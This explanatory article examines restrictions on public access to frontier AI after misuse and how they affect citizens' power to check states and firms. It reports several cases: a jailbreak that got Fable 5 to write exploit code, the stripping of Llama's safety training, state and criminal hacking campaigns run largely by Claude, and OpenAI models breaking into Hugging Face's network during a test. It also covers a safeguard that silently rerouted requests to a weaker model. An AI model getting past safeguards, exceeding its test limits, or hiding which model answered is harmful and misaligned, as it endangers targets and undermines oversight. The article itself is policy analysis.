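# Restricting Public Access to AI After Misuse, and What It Does to Citizens' Power to Check States and Firms

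## What are citizen counter-power and restricted access to AI?

Restricted access to AI means any limit that a developer or government places on who may use an AI model or what they may do with it. The usual reason is misuse, which means people intentionally using AI to cause harm, as distinct from accidents or models acting harmfully on their own. The most disputed restrictions apply to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Critics object that such limits leave the strongest tools with states and large firms and deprive everyone else of a means of keeping those institutions in check.

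The critics fear losing counter-power, which is the practical ability of citizens and independent groups to observe, resist or contest what states and large firms do. A legal right to inspect public records, for example, gives little practical power to someone who has forty thousand pages to read and only a weekend to read them.

### Observing, shielding and contesting

People exercise counter-power by observing the powerful (filming an arrest), shielding themselves from them (encrypting a message), and contesting their decisions (appealing a refused benefit). A capable AI model could plausibly help with each. It might search forty thousand pages of documents, find the security flaw that lets spyware into a phone, or draft the appeal.

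The term echoes "countervailing power", which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined in 1952. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he looked to a powerful seller's customers, suppliers and workers to restrain it, where economists had previously looked to rival sellers. American steelworkers still worked seventy-two hours a week in the early 1920s, and in Galbraith's account the steel companies' power over them led them to form a union. He thought the process was largely self-generating, because a strong firm gives the people facing it both a reason to organise and gains to share in. But they need "a certain minimum opportunity and capacity for organization", which small house-builders, buying materials in small lots from strong suppliers, never had.

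Shoppers mostly did not organise either. Galbraith argued that chain stores bargained with manufacturers on their behalf. In *Countervailing Power*, a dictionary entry on how the idea later developed, Snyder (2008) reports that economists still do not know whether the stores pass their discounts on, and that in some models stronger buyers raise consumer prices. It is similarly uncertain whether the public would benefit from a scheme in which approved organisations use a restricted AI model on its behalf.

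In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) use the title word, from the French for "below" and "to watch", for a form of observation in which people turn recording devices on the organisations that watch them. They tried this with wearable computers in the streets, shops and restaurants of a Canadian city. They wanted more equality between watcher and watched, and they distrusted privacy rules because outside agents would still control the data. Their best-known example is George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. The tape brought the officers to trial, but contestation still depended on the court, and the jury convicted none of them (a federal jury later convicted two).

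David Brin, a physicist and novelist, made the broader political case in his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society*. He called for "reciprocal transparency", meaning that if police cameras watch citizens, citizens should be able to watch police stations. According to P2P Foundation's summary, *Transparent Society*, Brin warned that restricting the flow of information would not stop governments, criminals and the rich from watching everybody else, and would only leave everybody else with fewer ways to watch them. The critics make very nearly the same argument about restricting AI models.

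It also meets the same objection, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier raised when he argued that mutual disclosure fails between people with unequal power. A police officer who demands identification can use it to search databases and open a file, but seeing the officer's badge gives the citizen no comparable power. *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier, 2008) argues that the more power someone already has, the more they gain from each new piece of information. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that free societies have long handled this by setting elites against one another and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations.

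Schneier's point also applies to AI. A ministry and a tenants' association with the same model would not have equal power, because the ministry also has the data, the staff and the legal authority. Equal access might still give citizens more counter-power than no access, and Schneier's essay offers an example from audio recording. Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old murder suspect, secretly used an MP3 player to record an interrogation that the detective later denied under oath had taken place. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

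### How a person reaches a model

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four are enough to follow the dispute, and they differ in what the provider can still do once people are using the model.

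| Form of access | What the provider can see | What the provider can refuse | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights (an open-weight model) | Nothing by default | Nothing, once someone has a copy | New downloads from official channels, but no existing copy |
| Hosted service (a hosted model) | Requests and answers | Particular requests, and particular users | An account, a feature or the whole model |
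| Gated access | Usually the same, plus the user's identity and purpose | Applicants, as well as requests | Approval of a person or organisation |
| No access | No outside use to see | Everyone | Nothing, since nobody outside has it |

Most of the policy argument stems from the difference between the top two rows. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the model's protections, cut someone off, or retire the model. A developer who publishes weights gives up all of these powers over downloaded copies. However, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that many people run open-weight models on commercial hosting platforms, where some monitoring remains possible because the operator knows which models it is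 serving.

For citizens, a provider's ability to see requests can be a drawback, because those requests may include a journalist's. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that people can run them locally without giving sensitive data to a third party. They also note that developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes research on those versions impossible to repeat. An organisation investigating a technology company might reasonably prefer a weaker model on its own machine to a stronger one on that company's servers.

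Gated access ranges from a short application form to a list of a few dozen approved institutions. One common version is a defender-first window, in which selected defenders, such as the maintainers of important software, get a capability before its general release. This is meant to let them fix the flaws the model finds before attackers can look for them.

None of these categories determines who can use a model in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a system available, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. Someone who downloads a very large model but has no hardware to run it on still lacks access. Open versions also arrive later, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the frontier.

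### Safeguards and marginal risk

Gated access limits who may use a capability, while safeguards limit what anyone may do with it by making a model refuse, block or reroute requests judged dangerous. Developers combine several safeguards, such as training the model to decline certain tasks and monitoring accounts after launch, because each one can fail. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

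A host can notice such attacks and fix the vulnerability, but users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards altogether. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

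Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other models, tools and sources. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it.

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
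5. Judge how easily new defences could absorb the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They provisionally judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a tuned image model lets people make these without the skill once required. The finding on software flaws describes the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of late 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed rivals.

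Marginal risk depends on substitutes, which are other ways to get a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or a foreign release. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, has the means to find a substitute. An opportunistic misuser has few resources and does harm mainly because a tool is easy to get, so they often will not look for one. A restriction may therefore stop opportunistic misusers while barely slowing sophisticated adversaries.

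What citizens lose from a restriction should also be measured against the models they can still use, but it seldom is. If a free model does nearly everything the restricted one does, then releasing the restricted one adds little danger, and withholding it deprives the public of little. Critics who say that restrictions both fail to stop attackers and badly harm the public have to explain why only attackers can find good substitutes. That is possible, since thieves and intelligence services have options that a local newspaper lacks, but it has to be shown for each capability.

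### The critics' argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave an early and full statement of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), written that July in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against harmful use, any more than a computer or a pen, so the only way to make it "safe" is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a narrow service instead. Those with the full model would then have far more power than those with the service. Anyone who wanted power would train a model, steal one, or get a job near one, and society would divide into "haves" and "have-nots". Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, while leaving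 development alone.

Parts of the essay are outdated. Howard thought a competitive model would cost about $100 million, which any large company could afford. He also argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found capabilities improving faster than many experts had expected. The argument also has an internal problem, because Howard's "haves" include organised crime, governments, and anybody whose friend passes on a copy of the weights, and if models leaked that freely, few people would be without access.

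Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a more guarded version of the case amid the restrictions of 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski grants that advanced models could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rejects "openness at all costs". But Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work on what, when training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and universities can barely reach the systems their own research made possible. The essay's term for this is a "permissioned frontier". Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own large-scale computing and access to the best models. This would help scientists first. It is less clear whether it would help a tenants' association, and the essay has little about citizens outside research.

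Neither essay states every step of its argument. The claim that restricting access to AI after misuse weakens citizens' counter-power depends on four premises, and evidence bears on each differently.

1. **Misuse, or the prospect of it, prompts restriction.** Restrictions that follow incidents or alarming test results would support this. Restrictions that follow a developer's commercial interest would count against it. Konwinski's main example looks like the latter: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted and then reversed a policy that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems.
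2. **Restriction falls on the public more than on states and large firms.** The evidence lies in the lists of approved users and in how long everyone else waits. The premise fails if independent groups get in on equal terms, or if an equivalent open-weight model reaches everybody before the gap matters.
3. **The withheld capability matters for counter-power.** Good evidence would be cases in which citizens exposed, blocked or overturned something with a frontier model and could not have done so with a weaker one. If money, legal standing or an indifferent judge is what really stops them, a better model changes little.
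4. **No other check replaces it.** Courts, regulators, newspapers, unions and auditors with gated access all restrain the powerful to some degree. If they manage it without public access to frontier models, the premise is false. If they lack the capability themselves, or hold it only by permission of the firms they examine, it gains support.

If restrictions turn out to serve commercial ends, citizens lose just as much and the restrictions lose their justification, so the argument holds without its opening premise, though it still needs the others. Of these, critics probably most often assume that capability matters for counter-power. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), an opinion article, even calls access to frontier models a gating factor on effective political participation, but it also holds that open weights are necessary for auditing but not sufficient, because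 computing power for training remains the bottleneck.

### The case for restriction

Defenders of restriction can accept all four premises and still think the restrictions are right. They are concerned for the same citizens, who gain nothing from equal access to a model if they die in an epidemic it helped cause. Wide access gives a capability to millions of people, and for some capabilities one malicious user is enough to cause serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues note that in cybersecurity an attacker needs only one working flaw, while the defender has to cover them all. Biology is more frightening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than showing that the models would help, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out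 that open weights come with "no undo button", so a developer who waits for proof may get it too late to act. The Singapore Consensus warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards.

The misuse of open image generators has already harmed citizens, and it has not made any government or company more accountable. In *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, published by Princeton Engineering in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said that concentration of power was perhaps the biggest danger of AI and called open models an antidote. But they made an exception for image and voice generators. People had widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. When someone used a closed Microsoft model to make such pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, a fix followed quickly,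 but no such fix exists for downloaded models.

Toh and Jain turn the case into a rule that access should be narrower and more conditional the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is. They would leave modest models open to all, even anonymously, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes, with identity checks and a log of every request. The scheme keeps open weights where they do little harm. It also makes the critics' second premise true by design, since the uses they foresee for frontier models include defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure, although auditors would have access too. The logs would also be a problem for anyone investigating a state that may demand them.

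According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the central disagreement over openness is about how much centralised control of AI is justified. The answer may well differ by capability. Hardly anyone needs help with a pathogen to check a government, so withholding that help takes almost nothing away from citizens' counter-power. It is harder to decide what help with software flaws to restrict, because an activist investigating how spyware got into a phone may type much the same request as an intruder trying to break into one. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a provider would struggle to tell the two apart.

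## Which AI capabilities have been restricted, and who kept access?

In 2026, developers and governments restricted help with software flaws more than any other AI capability. Almost every case involved Anthropic's models. The company had an unusually capable hacking model in the spring, and by June it had become the first AI developer the US government had ordered to restrict one.

### April: a model for selected defenders

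On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. In the company's own tests, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was twenty-seven years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic cited no attack carried out with the model. It restricted access because of the test results and chose the users itself.

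Those users joined Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access so they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners. Nine are technology or security companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, the only non-profit. None of the eleven is a newspaper, a union or a civil-liberties group. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on.

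Anthropic quickly expanded the list of organisations with access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system.

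The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, may also have used Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to another *Financial Times* report cited in June by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The public never got Mythos Preview, but after nine weeks it got a successor that would not do the work Mythos was famous for.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a few hours after Anthropic announced the larger list. The order sets up a voluntary review in which developers give federal agencies a new frontier model up to thirty days before release. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) traces the order to Mythos and calls it a sharp turn for an administration that had wanted as little AI regulation as possible.

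The order doesn't remove anyone's access to a model, but it lets agencies see one before the public can. It also spread testing among several security bodies, including the NSA, although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, might have expected the central role. Days later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to reports cited by the Center for AI Safety. That may matter more to people outside government than the thirty days, because CAISI's evaluations let them learn what a model could do without relying on the developer's claims.

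The review is still officially voluntary, but Lawfare, a legal publication, titled its October analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with Fable. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

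Anthropic said in its launch announcement that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting. That figure is an average over all users, and the safeguards affect some much more than others. Opus 4.8 took over most requests about biology and chemistry, so a microbiologist would rarely get an answer from Fable, while a novelist might never notice the rerouting. Anthropic admitted that it had set the classifiers broadly enough to catch harmless requests too, and promised to narrow them. It again cited a test, this time of a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Without any training for the task, the new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy.

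As a new condition of access, Anthropic would also keep all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for thirty days to look for misuse. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

One safeguard differed from the others because it protected Anthropic's position as well as the public. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which can be a cheap way to copy much of what the first can do. The Stimson Center says that when a request looked like distillation, Fable rerouted it to Opus 4.8 without telling the user. The Center for AI Safety describes the hidden safeguard more broadly, as covering help with developing frontier language models. A university group writing its own training code might trigger that safeguard without copying anything. Under either description, a researcher could have unknowingly published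 measurements of Opus as measurements of Fable. AI researchers objected loudly, and on June 11, after two days of secrecy, Anthropic apologised and made the rerouting visible but kept the restriction.

### The eighteen days in June

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive was an export control, a rule that lets a government block the transfer of technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

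Large firms lost access to these models for two weeks, as everyone else did, but they may have had alternatives. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were unaffected, and Mythos Preview, which had only ever been available to approved organisations, was not one of the two models the directive named.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 so that it identified a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports trying the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

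If that is right, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero. But Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted it back on sale. The Center for AI Safety also fairly pointed out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without these safeguards, so an easy way round them would be serious. The disagreement is about how much a jailbreak unlocks. Outside testers had spent more than a thousand hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and had not found one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. The Amazon technique seems to have been much narrower. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

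The directive also raised suspicions of a political motive. The Stimson Center points out that it came soon after Anthropic and the government clashed publicly over military use of Claude, and that a government can use export controls to discipline a company as well as to protect the country.

Approved US organisations regained access before the public did. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more capable version, to a set of these organisations after fourteen days without it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5, the guarded version, returned to users worldwide on July 1 after nineteen days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

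Five days is a short time, and the terms of the settlement probably matter more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, a large allocation of computing power, and its misuse reports before publication. Paying users got back a slightly more restricted model, and the government gained more access than it had before the dispute.

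### GPT-5.6 and the growth of approved access

On June 26, the day some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6, then its newest model, after discussions with the administration. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter in which five senators give this date and ask, among other things, for a fair process. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration had asked OpenAI to confine the model to vetted partners. Nobody published a jailbreak, a test result or a case of misuse to explain the limit. It was temporary, and OpenAI's public models have since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders have very little to contest when a government can restrict a release through discussions with the company.

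Over the following months Anthropic let organisations apply to join its private list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that in August business customers began to get indirect use of Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. When version 5.1 came out, vetted individuals could apply as well as organisations, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post by Liu, who applied.

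On October 6 the company merged its programmes into one with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says plainly that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that security teams can apply for whichever tier suits them. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, sets out what the tiers allow:

- **Defensive access** is for public bodies, companies and universities that monitor networks or analyse flaws.
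- **Red-team access** adds simulated attacks, but not tasks that could cause damage on a large scale.
- **Specialised access** is for a few institutions that test the protections of power grids, air traffic, telephone networks, transfers between banks and government systems.

Glasswing members moved straight into the specialised tier. New applicants need approval from both Anthropic and the US government. A foreign electricity company, for instance, must now get the US government's permission before it can test its own defences with the best available tool.

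Access is now wider than it was in April. A university security lab can apply for a tier meant for groups like it. A small group that investigates spyware might also qualify if it looks enough like a security team, but it would still have to tell an AI company who it is and what it is working on, and the company could turn it down.

Anthropic has kept the two versions separate. On November 9 it released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of words by which developers charge for text) and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

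### November: a pause with no end date

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He said the classifiers that catch misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and he gave no date for that. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale.

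Several headlines confused this release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect its weights from theft and work on the model's alignment, roughly whether it does what people intend. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The release pause could give some groups an advantage over others because it concerns models Anthropic already has. The training delay does not, since nobody can use a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic says it has limited its own staff's use of one of its existing models while it strengthens its monitoring. It has also given outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, access similar to an employee's.

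Holding back a finished product brings no obvious quick commercial gain, but investors were not alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier in the month, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose about 7% when trading opened.

### The July dispute over open weights

None of these gates applies to a model that people can download. Officials in Washington began to worry about that in July 2026 because of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones,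 but adds that detailed standards for American models did not yet exist.

The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It acknowledges that open weights carry real risks but opposes prohibition. The letter argues that defenders need comparable AI if attackers have advanced AI, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. It calls for legal remedies against those who unlawfully extract value from closed models, but opposes restricting distillation in general, which it considers an ordinary technique.

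More than 200 organisations signed the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend, while Anthropic never signed. Almost all the signatories are companies or investors, and the letter focuses on competition, customers and American leadership. It contains little about citizens who want to check a government, and one signatory, Palantir, sells data analysis to governments. An open-weight model would serve such citizens regardless of why a company published it, but these allies have their own reasons and may withdraw their support if their interests change.

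Anthropic's absence led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on the Monday, in a post that Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* summarises. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban on Chinese models would mostly bind law-abiding American businesses, not the actors people fear. Amodei also disputed the claim that open weights make AI safer or favour defenders, and asked instead for tighter controls on advanced chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests.

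The July reports describe options under discussion, not a ban in force. A ban would leave existing copies in circulation and would probably hurt universities and other institutions that have to obey it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The more concrete threat to those downloads came from Beijing. On October 16 two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. Twenty-three of the additions are in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. The draft would prohibit exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. It would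 also prohibit exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrict exporting those that discover software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export restrictions would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempt access through a programming interface, where the model stays on its owner's servers. This would leave foreign citizens with the less private option, since they could still send questions to a company in China, which can read them, but might lose the chance to run the model privately at home. It is unclear how the rule would treat published weights. In late October the restrictions were still in draft, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had just put the weights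 of its GLM-5.3 model online.

### What set off each restriction

Very few of these measures followed misuse. There are eight, excluding the executive order, which restricts nobody directly. Two of the eight, the American plans for Chinese models and the Chinese export list, were only proposals when last reported.

Tests of capabilities or safeguards explain most of the remaining measures, including the restricted access to Mythos Preview, Fable's rerouting of questions about hacking and biology, and the November pause. They probably also explain the limit on GPT-5.6, but this is a guess because the public explanation is so thin. Researchers' demonstration of a way past safeguards prompted only one measure, the June directive. Commercial or geopolitical rivalry best explains the distillation safeguard, the plans for Chinese models, and China's own draft list.

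None of the eight restrictions followed a publicly documented case in which someone used the restricted model to do harm. If copying a model counts as misuse, the number could rise to two, since Anthropic says it had caught large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and American officials made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories. The July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's network during a test was serious, but it doesn't count here because the models were acting on their own.

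In September, Anthropic blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. This response to suspected misuse was much narrower than June's general recall.

The critics' first premise, that misuse or the prospect of it prompts restriction, therefore holds mainly for the prospect. Acting early can be justified, since waiting for an epidemic before restricting help with pathogens would be a terrible policy. But it makes the reasons for a restriction harder for the public to check. An attack leaves victims and leads to investigations and perhaps a trial, whereas the result of an alarming test belongs to the developer or the government, and outsiders have to trust whoever ran it.

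### Who can use what in December 2026

| Who | What they can use | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | Released models and unreleased ones | Company rules. Anthropic has limited internal use of one frontier model and is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new one to improve later models |
| Governments | In the US, new models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees, and Mythos. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly have Mythos access too | Foreign bodies depend on Anthropic and on Washington, which cut off foreign users in June |
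| Approved firms and institutions | Mythos 5.2, with fewer blocks on cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI vets security users under a similar scheme | An application, a tier that fits their work and, for new members of the top tier, vetting with the US government |
| Paying users | Fable 5.2 and other public models. Claude's business customers can also have Mythos scan their code | Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and no newer Anthropic frontier model until the pause ends |
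| People who download weights | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models, several months behind the frontier | Their own hardware. New Chinese releases may depend on Beijing's final export list |

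## How serious is the misuse that restrictions aim to prevent?

People have already used AI models to hack companies and governments, defraud strangers, and make sexual images of others without their consent. There is no public record of anyone using a model to carry out a biological attack, the outcome developers fear most. The argument for restriction therefore rests partly on past harm and partly on test results and forecasts. The balance differs greatly between hacking, biology and images.

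### Hacking

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the work, a figure reported in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

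Security specialists doubted Anthropic's 80-90% estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even if the estimate is right, it measures labour saved. A state intelligence service could already break into a bank, so Claude probably added speed and extra targets more than any new ability.

Much more evidence is now available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them with the 2025 campaign.

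| Attackers | Targets | Part played by AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state group (2025) | About 30 companies and agencies | 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's disputed estimate | Some intrusions succeeded |
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Every stage, including rewriting malware that security products had detected | Over 300,000 national identity records from one government body, and mail from at least eight organisations |
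| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one large theft | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another firm |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Continuous searches for unknown software flaws | More than a dozen possible flaws in one month, and students' personal data from an education company |
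| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Scouting, code review and writing attack code | At least four websites breached, and about 140,000 records taken that included political opinions |

The activist's case is the most troubling for anyone who cares about citizens' power to check states and firms. One person, using other people's AI accounts, attacked the kind of organisation that citizens use to challenge governments. Anthropic says a campaign on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its report also covers spyware vendors and systems built to monitor dissidents, so the powerful are responsible for some of the misuse that restrictions aim to prevent.

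Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. It also sees only misuse of its own models. In an earlier study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware. It warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

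All the hacking in the September report involved Anthropic's ordinary public models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but the attackers also did a lot of damage without those two models. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes another case from the spring, the first zero-day exploit that Google believes someone developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it widely, but that their own errors probably hindered them. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google thought it unlikely that they had used Mythos.

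A controlled trial found that AI helped amateurs much less than these cases might suggest. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set hacking challenges for 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants.

 

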